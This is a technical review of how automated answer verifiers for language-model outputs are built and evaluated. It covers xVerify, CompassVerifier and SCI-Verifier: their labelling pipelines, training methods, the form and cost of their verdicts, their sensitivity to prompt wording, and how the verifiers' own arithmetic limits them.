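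A test set should contain no question that the verifier trained on, even with a different response. Otherwise the verifier could score well by memorizing which answers were right. A random split of the 1,625 AMC23 examples, which come from at most 40 questions, would put almost every question in both the training and test sets. The developer should split the questions before collecting responses, or at least before making synthetic variants, so that all versions of a question stay in the same set.

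Chen and colleagues used two separate evaluation sets. The test set draws on the same 17 datasets and 15 models as the training set. The generalisation set uses seven other datasets and adds four models that the verifier had not seen. Including synthetic variants as well as real responses, the test set has 6,122 examples and the generalisation set has 6,468.

The smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 96.9% on the test set and 95.5% on the generalisation set. GPT-4o, which was not trained on VAR, also dropped by about a point, so most of the small model's drop probably comes from harder examples. In mathematics, however, the small model fell from 94.6% to 91.9%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.9% to 94.7%, so the small model had apparently overfitted somewhat to its training datasets.

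Liu and colleagues made sure VerifierBench did not overlap with their training data. Most of its examples are disputed cases labelled by humans, which lowers models' scores and makes those scores hard to compare with accuracy in everyday use.

### When the labellers share an error

All of these procedures treat agreement between machine labels as a sign that the label is right, which works well when the errors are independent. On Chen and colleagues' test set, GPT-4o with reasoning disagreed with the human labels about 3% of the time. Over two rounds of labelling, both labels would be wrong on about 0.09% of examples if the errors were independent, and on about 3% if GPT-4o made the same mistakes each time. The true figure is probably between these, because the two rounds used different prompts but the same model. Comparing the two labels would not reveal these shared errors.

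Using more models helps only if they fail in different ways. CompassVerifier-32B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, so all three models that labelled Feng and colleagues' data come from the Qwen family. Taking three votes from one model mainly reveals its inconsistent answers and can miss mistakes it makes every time. If both Qwen3 models make the same mistake in every vote, they outvote CompassVerifier-32B six to three. That split is not close enough to go to o3, so the wrong label stays in the training data.

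Errors can also pass from one project to the next. DeepSeek-V3 labelled much of the data for CompassVerifier, which then labelled data for CoSineVerifier. A mistake that CompassVerifier learned from DeepSeek-V3 could reappear as one of the votes on CoSineVerifier's data and look like independent evidence.

The harm from errors the judges share depends on what the developer does with the examples they agree on. VAR keeps these examples in the training set, so the verifier learns the shared errors. Liu and colleagues dropped the examples on which their Qwen2.5 models agreed, so no wrong label from that stage entered the training set. But they then trained CompassVerifier from models of the same family. If all three judges misread a certain kind of answer, CompassVerifier probably started with the same weakness, and the filter had removed the examples that could have corrected it. Math-Verify's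 vote reduced this risk on three mathematical datasets, because rules and language models tend to make different mistakes.

#### What people catch

When models give an example the same wrong label, human reviewers can correct it only if they see the example. In the training sets, reviewers mostly saw examples on which the models disagreed. Chen and colleagues did better by also sending reviewers the harder mathematical examples, even when the two GPT-4o labels agreed.

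Checking a small random sample of the examples on which the models agreed would show how often those labels are wrong. If a person checks 300 of them and finds no wrong labels, the true error rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). If the person finds ten, the rate is around 3%, and the errors show which kinds of answer need more checking. None of the three projects reports an error rate for these labels, although the check would take one person a few days at most.

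Annotators also can't judge every field, so Chen and colleagues let theirs skip examples from unfamiliar ones and passed these to more qualified annotators. Labels depend on the reference answer too, which all these projects instruct annotators to treat as correct. Feng and colleagues used models to analyze their disputed cases and traced 6% of them, about 3,800 examples, to a faulty question or reference answer. A careful annotator who only compares a model's answer with the reference would not notice most of these faults.

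#### What symbolic checks catch

A computer algebra program gives more assurance that a generated formula is correct than any number of agreeing language models, because it isn't prone to the same errors. If DeepSeek-V3 expands (x + 1)² as x² + x + 1, the program will find that the two expressions differ by x and reject the variant.

The check tests only whether two formulas are mathematically equivalent, not whether the variant meets the question's requirements. It would pass (x² − 1)/(x + 1) as a variant of x − 1 even if the question required the simplest form. The two expressions also differ at x = −1, where the fraction is undefined, but a program that cancels the common factor will normally ignore this. An exact check also rejects rounded decimals, even when the question allows rounding.

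Developers need a separate way to handle answers that the program cannot parse. Discarding them all would remove many of the unusual forms that the verifier is supposed to learn from the synthetic examples.

### Scientific answers

Outside mathematics, there is often no program that can settle whether two answers are equivalent. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SCI-Verifier* (ICLR 2026) when they built training and test data for mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions.

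The data for SCI-VerifyBench began with more than 100,000 responses from eight models to about 15,000 questions. Models also wrote five equivalent answers to each of 500 questions per subject, 12,500 answers in all. Five models then labelled the real and synthetic answers. People labelled 5,000 of the most disputed ones, with at least two annotators for each and a third if they disagreed. Most of these either went into SCI-VerifyBench, a test set of 2,500 examples, or remained available for training.

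For the training set, Zheng and colleagues used the opposite filter from Liu's and Feng's teams, removing examples on which the labelling models disagreed substantially. This left 14,000 examples, most with machine labels only. The remaining labels are cleaner because disputed labels are more likely to be wrong, but the filter also removes many of the hardest examples and keeps every error that the models share. Three of the five labelling models, including CompassVerifier-32B, belong to the Qwen family or derive from it. Three of the five had also written some of the answers they were judging.

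The synthetic answers need especially careful labelling by these labellers, because the prompts that produced them contain false equivalents. One prompt lists "ice bath" and "room temperature" as other ways to write 80 °C, and another lists "trace product" for a yield of 85%. A mathematical prompt rewrites the interval from 0 to 1 as a list of five numbers. The models that checked the results removed those that were clearly wrong. Any false equivalents that remained would be useful examples of wrong answers if the labellers marked them as wrong, but would otherwise train the verifier to accept wrong answers.

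Other cases need specialist knowledge. The same temperature prompt includes "reflux", which means boiling a mixture while condensing the vapour back into it. This matches 80 °C for a reaction in ethanol, which boils at about 78 °C, but not for one in water. A biology prompt lets the model swap similar amino acids in a protein, such as lysine and arginine. This assumes that the protein will still fold into the same shape, which nobody can confirm by reading the two sequences.

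Even a correct conversion may not answer the question. One chemistry question gives the systematic name of a compound and asks for its SMILES string, a notation that writes a molecular structure as a line of text. One of the "equivalent" answers that a model generated is the systematic name itself. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to treat answers as equivalent if each could be transformed into the other. Taken literally, that rule would accept the name, and so would software that converts both answers to the same structure. A labeller has to read the question to see that the response only repeats the name given there.

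Despite these problems, the small dataset worked well. Zheng and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on their 14,000 examples and on a public collection of more than 180,000 made for reward models. Training on their own data gave strong results on three benchmarks, both with fine-tuning alone and with reinforcement learning added. Training on the larger collection worked reasonably well with fine-tuning but gained less from reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the collection's uneven quality. One of the three benchmarks comes from the same pipeline as their training data, so it favours their set. The two datasets also differ in subject matter as well as label quality. None of the projects tested whether keeping or removing disputed examples gives a better verifier.

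## Training the verifier and choosing the form of its verdict

A developer with labelled examples still has to choose which model to train, how to train it and what it should output. A label-only verifier outputs only its verdict, usually as a single token (a word or part of a word). A reasoning verifier first writes a comparison of the two answers, which can take hundreds of tokens, and then gives its verdict.

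### Fine-tuning on labels

Developers usually start from a general-purpose model and adapt it by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given output for each input. For a label-only verifier, the input x contains the instructions, the question, the response and the reference answer. The output y is the label, such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". Training changes the model's weights θ to minimise a loss, which Zheng and colleagues write as:

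L(θ) = −E[log π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the right output, and E is the average over the examples. If the label is "Correct" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the label is "Incorrect" and the model assigns it only 0.2, the loss is 1.61, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions of xVerify in this way, from models of five families with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used QLoRA, which compresses and freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices added alongside them. The "rank" sets how thin these matrices are. At xVerify's rank of 8, the pair added to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. This saves a lot of memory. The other projects in the table retrained every weight.

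| | xVerify | CompassVerifier | SCI-Verifier, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | five families, 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | Qwen3 base models, 4B and 8B |
| Weights trained | added matrices only | all | all |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model's weights. After trying other settings, Chen and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.0001 and a single pass through the training data. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on eight A100 GPUs in batches of 32 examples, so one pass through its 96,832 examples took only about 3,000 updates.

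The verifier's maximum input length also has to be large enough to hold the whole response. Liu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Zheng and colleagues list a limit of 1,024 tokens for fine-tuning, although the responses in their benchmark average 2,980. If their training responses were similarly long, that limit would have cut short or excluded many of them.

### What size buys

Chen et al. and Liu et al. both trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with different results. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "unseen" columns refer to xVerify's generalisation set.

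| Size | xVerify, test set | xVerify, unseen datasets | xVerify, unseen mathematics | CompassVerifier, VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 96.85 | 95.53 | 91.94 | |
| 1.5B | 97.17 | 96.03 | 93.12 | |
| 3B | 97.27 | 96.23 | 94.15 | 85.0 |
| 7B | 97.50 | 96.37 | 94.87 | 87.5 |
| 14B | 97.16 | 96.65 | 95.74 | |
| 32B | 97.40 | 96.60 | 95.59 | 90.8 |

On its own test set, xVerify's accuracy levels off at about 7B parameters. The 7B model beats the 32B model by only about six verdicts out of 6,122, so accuracy looks flat above 7B rather than falling. The 14B and 32B models also lost less accuracy than the smaller ones on unseen datasets. This counts against Chen and colleagues' suspicion that the larger models overfitted to the training data, because overfitted models should lose the most accuracy on unseen datasets.

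CompassVerifier gained 5.8 points between 3B and 32B. One likely reason is that VerifierBench, which Liu and colleagues built mainly from disputed cases, leaves more room for improvement than xVerify's test set. The gains also depended on the type of answer. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 79.9% on formulas and from 80.8% to 93.6% on answers with several parts, but only from 95.7% to 96.2% on multiple choice. Multiple-choice and classification questions make up 43% of xVerify's test set, and even the smallest xVerify model gets about 98% or more of them right.

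The difficulty of the test can't be the whole explanation, though, because extra size hardly helped xVerify even on hard cases. In Liu and colleagues' tests on VerifierBench, its 0.5B model scored 79.8% and an 8B model 80.8%. The remaining difference probably comes from training. The data for xVerify kept the easy examples, and the matrices added to the model may have been too small for a large model to learn much. Some of xVerify's errors may also reflect labelling rules that differ from Liu and colleagues', which a larger model wouldn't fix, but no experiment separates these explanations.

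Training a small model as a verifier can improve results more than switching to a larger general-purpose model. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that reasons before giving its verdict, beat Qwen3-4B by 1.2 points on SCI-VerifyBench and 3.9 points on VerifierBench. Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier-4B from the base version of Qwen3-4B, and it beat Qwen3-235B by 9.8 and 4.0 points on the same two benchmarks.

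Larger models also take longer. In Chen and colleagues' timings, 200 verdicts took 40 seconds on average with the 0.5B model on one GPU, 67 seconds with the 7B model on one GPU, and 91 seconds with the 32B model on two. The largest model therefore used about 4.6 times as much GPU time as the smallest. Using a larger model barely improves the verdicts when the answers are option letters or class labels.

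### Training a verifier to reason first

The loss for a reasoning verifier is the same, but the output y now contains a written comparison followed by the verdict. For SCI-Verifier, Zheng and colleagues used large models to generate these comparisons, with rejection sampling, which produces several attempts and keeps only the acceptable ones. They kept only the closing summary from reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering, and discarded overlong or badly structured comparisons from other models.

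Zheng and colleagues found that training the verifier on short comparisons worked better than training it on the full reasoning, which made outputs much longer without improving accuracy. They consider verification a fairly simple task that a few fixed checks can settle.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with a method called DAPO. The verifier writes several outputs for the same example, and each output i gets a reward Rᵢ. The method then calculates how much better or worse each output did than the rest of its group:

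Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the verifier judges one example eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If six verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then gets an A of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and DAPO skips the example.

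Zheng and colleagues reduced the reward for outputs that exceeded a maximum length. The penalty grew in proportion to the excess, and outputs that went past a further buffer earned no reward. They also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples in this stage, so that the verifier could not do well by favouring one label.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best, especially across different test sets. Fine-tuning alone gave fairly strong results, but reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model did poorly.

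The next table compares the result with other verifiers in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of output tokens.

| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 85.4% (485) | 92.4% (703) | 88.9% (470) |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3% (491) | 93.0% (637) | 90.3% (394) |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% (385) | 91.8% (203) | 90.4% (246) |
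| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0% (212) | 89.9% (1) | 88.3% (1) |
| xVerify-8B | 75.2% (1) | 78.0% (1) | 83.2% (1) |

SCI-Verifier-8B roughly matched GPT-5 even on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, which do not come from the same pipeline as its training data. It also beat CompassVerifier-32B, which is four times its size, by 3.1 and 2.0 points on these benchmarks. It was weaker in chemistry, where it scored 80.6% against GPT-5's 88.0%.

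### Does reasoning improve the verdict?

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy as a verifier. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the xVerify test set with and without it. Reasoning raised the cost from $13.09 to $20.15 and accuracy from 96.39% to 96.95%, or about 34 more correct verdicts at roughly 21 cents each. About 19 of them were on classification questions and only about two on mathematics, where one might expect reasoning to help most. On the generalisation set, accuracy fell slightly with reasoning, from 96.18% to 95.92%.

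Feng and colleagues tested CompassVerifier in both forms. Their "SCI-Bench" is SCI-VerifyBench.

| Verifier | Output tokens | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-7B, label-only | 1 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B, reasoning | 235 | 93.5% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, label-only | 1 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, reasoning | 213 | 95.9% | 86.5% | 85.5% |

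Reasoning lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons and raised it in one, by 0.2 points. The largest drops were 2.6 and 2.4 points, both on VerifyBench-Hard.

Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. When they prompted general-purpose models of several sizes to reason before giving a verdict, accuracy rose on both VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard. They also trained verifiers with and without reasoning on the same data, and the version without reasoning was substantially less accurate. This second comparison is the fairest evidence because each verifier was tested in the form it was trained for.

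These findings are compatible if the benefit of reasoning depends on the model's training and the difficulty of the cases. CompassVerifier was trained mainly to give immediate verdicts, so asking it to reason probably departs from that training. GPT-4o was already right about 96% of the time on Chen and colleagues' data, which left little room for improvement. SCI-Verifier was trained to make short comparisons and had to judge many answers that need rewriting before they match.

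Asking a label-only verifier to reason is therefore a poor way to improve it. A developer whose data contain many formulas or unit conversions should train a verifier to reason, or choose one that already does. For simple answers, a label-only verifier is usually enough.

### The cost of a million verdicts

Most of the tokens in a verification job are usually in the input. The average response in SCI-VerifyBench is 2,980 tokens long, and the instructions, question and reference answer add about 520 more. A million verdicts therefore require about 3.5 billion input tokens, whichever form the verdict takes. The next table adds the output and uses invented prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for every model. In practice, larger models cost more per token.

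| Form of verdict | Output tokens per verdict | Output for a million verdicts | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 1 | 1 million | 3.50 billion | $350 |
| CompassVerifier-7B, reasoning | 235 | 235 million | 3.74 billion | $444 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B, on VerifierBench | 637 | 637 million | 4.14 billion | $605 |
| Qwen3-235B, on VerifierBench | 5,044 | 5.04 billion | 8.54 billion | $2,368 |

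CompassVerifier's reasoning multiplies the output by 235 but raises total tokens by only 7% and the cost by 27%. The percentage increase in cost is larger when the inputs are short. If another program extracted the final answers first, leaving 550 input tokens per verdict, the cost would fall to about $55 for labels alone and about $149 with reasoning, or 2.7 times as much. GPT-4o's actual bills work out at about $2,140 per million label-only verdicts and $3,290 with reasoning, a 54% increase that falls between these two cases.

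Reasoning adds proportionally more to a verifier's running time than to its token count, because a model can read all the input tokens in parallel but has to write output tokens one at a time. Chen and colleagues timed Prometheus-7B, a judge that writes feedback before its score, at 881 seconds for 200 responses, about 13 times as long as xVerify-7B. The delay matters most in reinforcement learning, where policy updates may have to wait for rewards.

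A small reasoning verifier can still need less computation than a large label-only one. A common rule of thumb is that processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. For the inputs above, a 32B label-only verifier needs about 224 trillion operations per verdict, while an 8B verifier that writes 637 tokens needs about 66 trillion. The real saving is smaller because GPUs process input tokens more efficiently than they generate output tokens.

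A developer can also combine the forms. A label-only verifier gives a probability for each verdict, so it can judge every case and the developer can send only the low-confidence ones to SCI-Verifier-8B. If 10% of cases were sent on, the cost at the invented prices would be about $411 instead of $605. This works only if most of the label-only verifier's errors are among the low-confidence cases, which the developer would have to check on labelled data.

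### The third verdict: invalid

CompassVerifier outputs A for correct, B for incorrect and C for invalid. C covers responses that are truncated, repetitive or mostly garbled, that refuse to answer, or that ask for more information or internet access. But if a model works through a problem and then fails to give a clear answer, or declares the question unanswerable, the verdict is B.

This distinction is difficult for general-purpose models. The table gives accuracy on VerifierBench, averaged over its four subject areas. The first column counts invalid responses as incorrect.

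| Verifier | Two verdicts | Three verdicts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 46.1% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 67.7% | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 74.4% | 4.7 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 85.8% | 1.7 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 89.4% | 1.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost more than the 7% of test items that are invalid, so it probably also called many ordinary wrong answers invalid.

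Faulty questions and incomplete reference answers also belong in C, but Liu and colleagues' prompt instructs the verifier to treat the question and the reference as always right and never to question them. A verifier that follows this instruction will not report such faults, so developers should look for them separately.

The two kinds of invalid case also need different treatment. Developers should remove a faulty question for every model under test. They should count a truncated response as a failure or run the model again with a higher length limit, because excluding truncated responses would inflate the score of a model that runs out of space on hard questions. Liu and colleagues' prompts for reasoning verdicts instruct the verifier to record whether a response was incomplete, repetitive or a refusal, which helps identify truncated responses.

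### Sensitivity to the prompt

Changing the wording of a verifier's prompt can affect its accuracy as much as using a larger model would. Zheng and colleagues tested each verifier with its default prompt and with the xVerify prompt, which they modified to allow reasoning.

| Verifier | VerifyBench-Hard, default | VerifyBench-Hard, xVerify prompt | SCI-VerifyBench, default | SCI-VerifyBench, xVerify prompt |
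|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 88.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.3% | 84.7% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

With a new prompt, SCI-Verifier-8B lost less than a point on each of VerifyBench-Hard and SCI-VerifyBench, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct lost 13.3 points on VerifyBench-Hard. But the new prompt sometimes raised scores. GPT-OSS-20B gained 7.8 points on SCI-VerifyBench, so its score with the default prompt understated its ability.

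CompassVerifier may have lost accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard partly because the new prompt changed the form of its verdict. Its default there was a one-token verdict, but the new prompt allowed it to reason, and reasoning also lowered its accuracy in Feng and colleagues' tests. On SCI-VerifyBench, where it already wrote about 160 to 210 tokens by default, the new prompt did not lower its accuracy.

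Liu and colleagues tried to make CompassVerifier less sensitive to prompt wording by training it on a mix of prompts rewritten in many ways. But when they switched to the prompt supplied with VerifyBench, the 32B model's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard fell from 89.7% to 86.8%, and its F1 from 81.1% to 74.3%. Neither xVerify, which Chen and colleagues trained on a single template, nor a 7B verifier from Tencent could follow the new prompt at all.

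Differences in prompts and test set-ups also make scores from separate papers hard to compare. When CompassVerifier-7B outputs only a label, Feng and colleagues report a score of 85.2% on VerifyBench-Hard, Zheng and colleagues 87.5% and Liu and colleagues 88.1%. With reasoning, the same model scored 84.2% on SCI-VerifyBench in Feng and colleagues' tests and 76.3% in Zheng and colleagues'. Gaps this large could reverse the ranking of two verifiers.

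It is safest to use the prompt the verifier was trained with and to repeat the tests after any change to that prompt. Stability across prompts may also have a drawback. The verifier may have learned fixed rules during training, in which case a new instruction, such as a stricter rounding rule, may have little effect.

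## How far the verifier's own arithmetic limits it

Deciding whether two answers match sometimes takes arithmetic, which a verifier without tools has to do itself. A reasoning verifier can write out the steps, but a label-only verifier has to do the calculation internally while producing a single token. Feng and colleagues argue that this limits verifiers such as xVerify and CompassVerifier, however carefully their developers build the training examples. If they are right, a developer whose questions have numerical answers may gain more from a calculator or a stronger model than from more labeled examples.

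### The ceiling argument

A verifier can make many comparisons without calculating, such as matching "the answer is B" with B, or "alpha" with α. Other comparisons require it to simplify an expression, substitute the value of a physical constant or compare two matrices with hundreds of entries. Feng and colleagues report that language models often misjudge these.

In one worked case, the problem is to find the exact time a block takes to slide down a moving wedge. The reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds, and the response is 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5. The form of the two expressions doesn't show whether they are equal, so the verifier has to evaluate both. The reference comes to about 3.44 and the response to about 4.89, so the response is wrong.

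A rough estimate is enough here only because the response has an algebra mistake in its last step. The previous line, √(8/(5 − 2.5√3)), is about 3.46, and a verifier would need three correct digits to tell this from 3.44. Some comparisons need every digit, such as the one between a response of 2⁶⁴ and a reference answer of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, which is smaller by one.

A model that makes mistakes in such calculations will give some wrong verdicts, even if it finds every final answer and recognises every synonym. Let c be the share of items that need a calculation, m the verifier's accuracy on items that need only matching, and k its accuracy on items that need a calculation. Its overall accuracy is then:

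A = (1 − c)·m + c·k

With c = 0.3, m = 0.98 and k = 0.7, A is 0.896. Perfect matching would raise A only to 0.91, while perfect calculation would raise it to 0.986. The next table varies c and keeps m and k fixed.

| Share needing calculation | Accuracy | With perfect matching | With perfect calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 99.2% |

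At these accuracies, the calculation items cause more errors than the matching items once they exceed about 6% of the total.

The formula is true for any division of the items into two groups, so it proves nothing by itself. The argument also depends on c being large and on poor arithmetic keeping k well below m.

The value of k can be higher than the share of calculations that the model can do, because a verifier that guesses will be right about half the time if right and wrong answers are equally common. For example, a k of 0.7 could come from a model that does 40% of the calculations correctly and guesses the rest.

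### Accuracy by subject and type of answer

VerifierBench sorts its items by subject and type of answer, not by whether they need a calculation, so it provides only indirect evidence about c and k. In Liu and colleagues' results, every trained verifier scored lowest on mathematics. CompassVerifier-32B scored 84.1% on mathematics, 91.8% on science, 92.1% on general reasoning and 95.1% on knowledge questions. But science, where units and constants should cause errors, was not unusually hard, and GPT-4.1 scored higher on it (88.4%) than on any other subject.

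The types of answer give a more detailed picture. The error counts in this table follow from the published accuracies of CompassVerifier-32B.

| Type of answer | Items | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 343 | 79.9% | 69 |
| Number | 434 | 80.9% | 83 |
| Short text | 354 | 88.4% | 41 |
| Sequence | 468 | 93.2% | 32 |
| Several parts | 281 | 93.6% | 18 |
| Yes or no | 46 | 95.7% | 2 |
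| Multiple choice | 891 | 96.2% | 34 |

Formulas and numbers make up 28% of the items and 54% of the errors. If these were exactly the items that need a calculation, c would be 0.28, k about 0.80 and m about 0.94. Perfect verdicts on them would raise overall accuracy from 90% to 95.5%, compared with 94.6% for perfect verdicts on the other items.

The division is rough, because a verifier can match 42 with 42 without calculating, while some answers with several parts do need a calculation. Some of the errors on formulas and numbers also come from misjudging the form the question asks for.

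Scores on sequence answers are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that no other verifier or general-purpose model of similar size to CompassVerifier-7B had an F1 above 40 on these answers. For example, xVerify-8B had an F1 of 35.3 but an accuracy of 88.3%. The two differ so much because most of the sequences are wrong. The reported scores imply that xVerify-8B accepted only 15 correct sequences, whereas CompassVerifier-32B accepted 47. xVerify-8B must therefore have rejected at least 32 correct sequences, more than half of its 55 errors.

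Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to matching long answers element by element, which takes care but no arithmetic. A few lines of code can do this matching perfectly, so the results support giving a verifier tools, but they don't show that it calculates badly.

Feng and colleagues also cite o3's score of 87.5% on SCI-VerifyBench, the best among the models they tested without tools, as a sign that even strong models struggle with calculation. However, GPT-4o scored 86.0%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 82.0%. If arithmetic were the main obstacle, o3 should have been much further ahead. Scores this close suggest an obstacle that all the models share, such as doubtful labels or unstated conventions.

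### Comparing is easier than solving

A model can judge answers to problems it can't solve. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B solved at most 41% of the problems in PrincipiaBench, their benchmark of complex mathematical answers. As a verifier, it matched the human labels on 92% of the disputed responses to such problems. The figures for o3 were 63% and 94%. The disputed responses aren't a random sample, but the difference between solving and judging is too large for that to explain much of it.

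We can infer little about a model's k from its score on hard problems, because checking a response can take much less work than solving the problem. Solving the wedge problem means writing down the forces on two moving bodies and deriving their accelerations, while checking a response to it means evaluating two square roots. Sometimes a verifier can reject a formula after substituting a single number for x.

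Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge responses. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and computed the answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, wrote 4,530 responses. Three models then judged them, with and without the computed answer and a written tolerance.

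| Judge | With reference and tolerance | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 49.2% |

Only 20.4% of the responses were right, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 79.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 did little better than that without the reference but was almost perfect with it. Much of the loss comes from missing data, because a model can't calculate the median of records it isn't given. Giving the judge passages from the research literature raised its accuracy only to 86.1%.

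Very small models can also do well on ordinary items. The 0.5B version of xVerify roughly matches GPT-4o on xVerify's own test set and falls behind mainly in mathematics. On unseen datasets, Chen and colleagues found that the 14B version was about four points more accurate than the 0.5B version in mathematics, but the two were within about half a point of each other on multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions.

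This pattern fits the ceiling argument, although a larger model can also parse more notation. The effect is much smaller than in the example where k is 0.7.

### What the 25% figure counts

The most direct evidence that a verifier's own arithmetic limits it seems to be Feng and colleagues' error analysis. They sorted the disputed cases from their training data by error type and report that "Calculation Inaccuracy" was the largest category, at 25.1%. They conclude that existing verifiers are weak at calculation.

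The category descriptions don't support that conclusion well, because they mostly describe faults in the response rather than mistakes by the verifier that judged it. A case counts as a calculation inaccuracy if "the final numerical value is mathematically incorrect". Other categories cover responses that break off or repeat themselves, and models that abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

The way Feng and colleagues sorted the cases adds to the doubt. Qwen3-32B assigned the categories, and o3 condensed them into 15 types. In the prompt they publish for this analysis, they ask a model to find the flaw in an incorrect verification by comparing it with a correct one, but they describe both verifications only as "[Correct]" or "[Incorrect]". A model given only these verdicts can't tell whether the verifier multiplied wrongly, misread the question or overlooked the final answer, so it may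 classify what is wrong with the response instead.

The 25.1% is therefore probably the share of disputed cases in which the response gave a wrong number. To show that wrong numbers are hard to judge, we would also need to know their share of the million or so cases on which the labelling models agreed. Wrong numbers may be common in both groups, especially since the collection is mostly mathematics and science.

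Even if the categories did describe the verifiers' mistakes, calculation would not be the main problem. The next table groups the 15 categories by what a verifier must get right.

| What the verdict depends on | Categories | Share of disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a number is right | calculation | 25.1% |
| Whether two answers match exactly | comparison | 19.6% |
| What the question requires | format, completeness, rounding and endpoints, simplification, special constraints | 45.0% |
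| Whether the question and reference are sound | invalid query | 6.0% |
| Whether the response gives a clear answer | seven rare categories | 4.3% |

The requirements of the question account for nearly twice as many cases as calculation does.

A better test would run the same verifier twice on the same items, adding the decimal value of each expression to the prompt the second time. The number of wrong verdicts that became right would be a fair estimate of how many errors came from arithmetic. The verifier would still have to decide whether an equal value was enough to mark an answer correct.

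### Three different causes of error

A wrong verdict can come from poor arithmetic, from misunderstanding what the question requires, or from a doubtful label in the benchmark. A benchmark score doesn't separate these causes, though each needs a different remedy.

A calculator can fix a verifier's poor arithmetic but not its other weaknesses, and it can make a misunderstanding of the question worse. Suppose a question asks for √72 in its simplest form, the reference is 6√2 and the response is 3√8. Both expressions equal about 8.49, so a verifier that relies on the calculator will accept a response that should fail. A response that should pass can also differ numerically from the reference. If a question asks by how much a quantity fell, Liu and colleagues accept −5 for a reference of 5. Conventions for units and rounding cause many similar cases.

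Liu and colleagues list 28 patterns of right and wrong answers that model judges tend to misjudge. About seven depend on a calculation, such as converting a unit, comparing two complicated formulas or expanding a large power. Most of the others concern the required format, the number of answers, the endpoints of an interval, or which statement in a long response is final. Some patterns may be far more common than others, so these counts don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

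Zhao and colleagues built AutoVerifier, which adds small pieces of code to catch recurring mistakes by a general-purpose model, in this case the newer GPT-5.4-Mini. They developed the code on separate examples and then ran it on four benchmarks, where it corrected 149 of the model's errors.

| Type of comparison | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Invalid or contradictory responses | 38 |
| Boundary and format cases | 24 |
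| Numbers and units | 22 |
| Options and yes-or-no verdicts | 20 |
| Symbolic mathematics and intervals | 19 |
| Finding the final answer | 15 |
| Strings and sequences | 11 |

Numbers, units and symbolic mathematics account for 41 of the 149 corrections, or 28%. Some of these 41 probably concern conventions, such as whether a missing unit matters, rather than arithmetic. But the code gives a verdict only when a simple rule clearly applies, and it left nearly 600 of the model's roughly 730 errors uncorrected. Long calculations could be more common among those.

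Many of the remaining disagreements with the benchmark labels may not be the verifier's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 such cases from their finished system and attributed 53 to faulty annotation or ambiguity and 27 to the verifier. They may have been lenient in judging their own system, but doubtful labels lower the measured accuracy of every verifier, however well it calculates.

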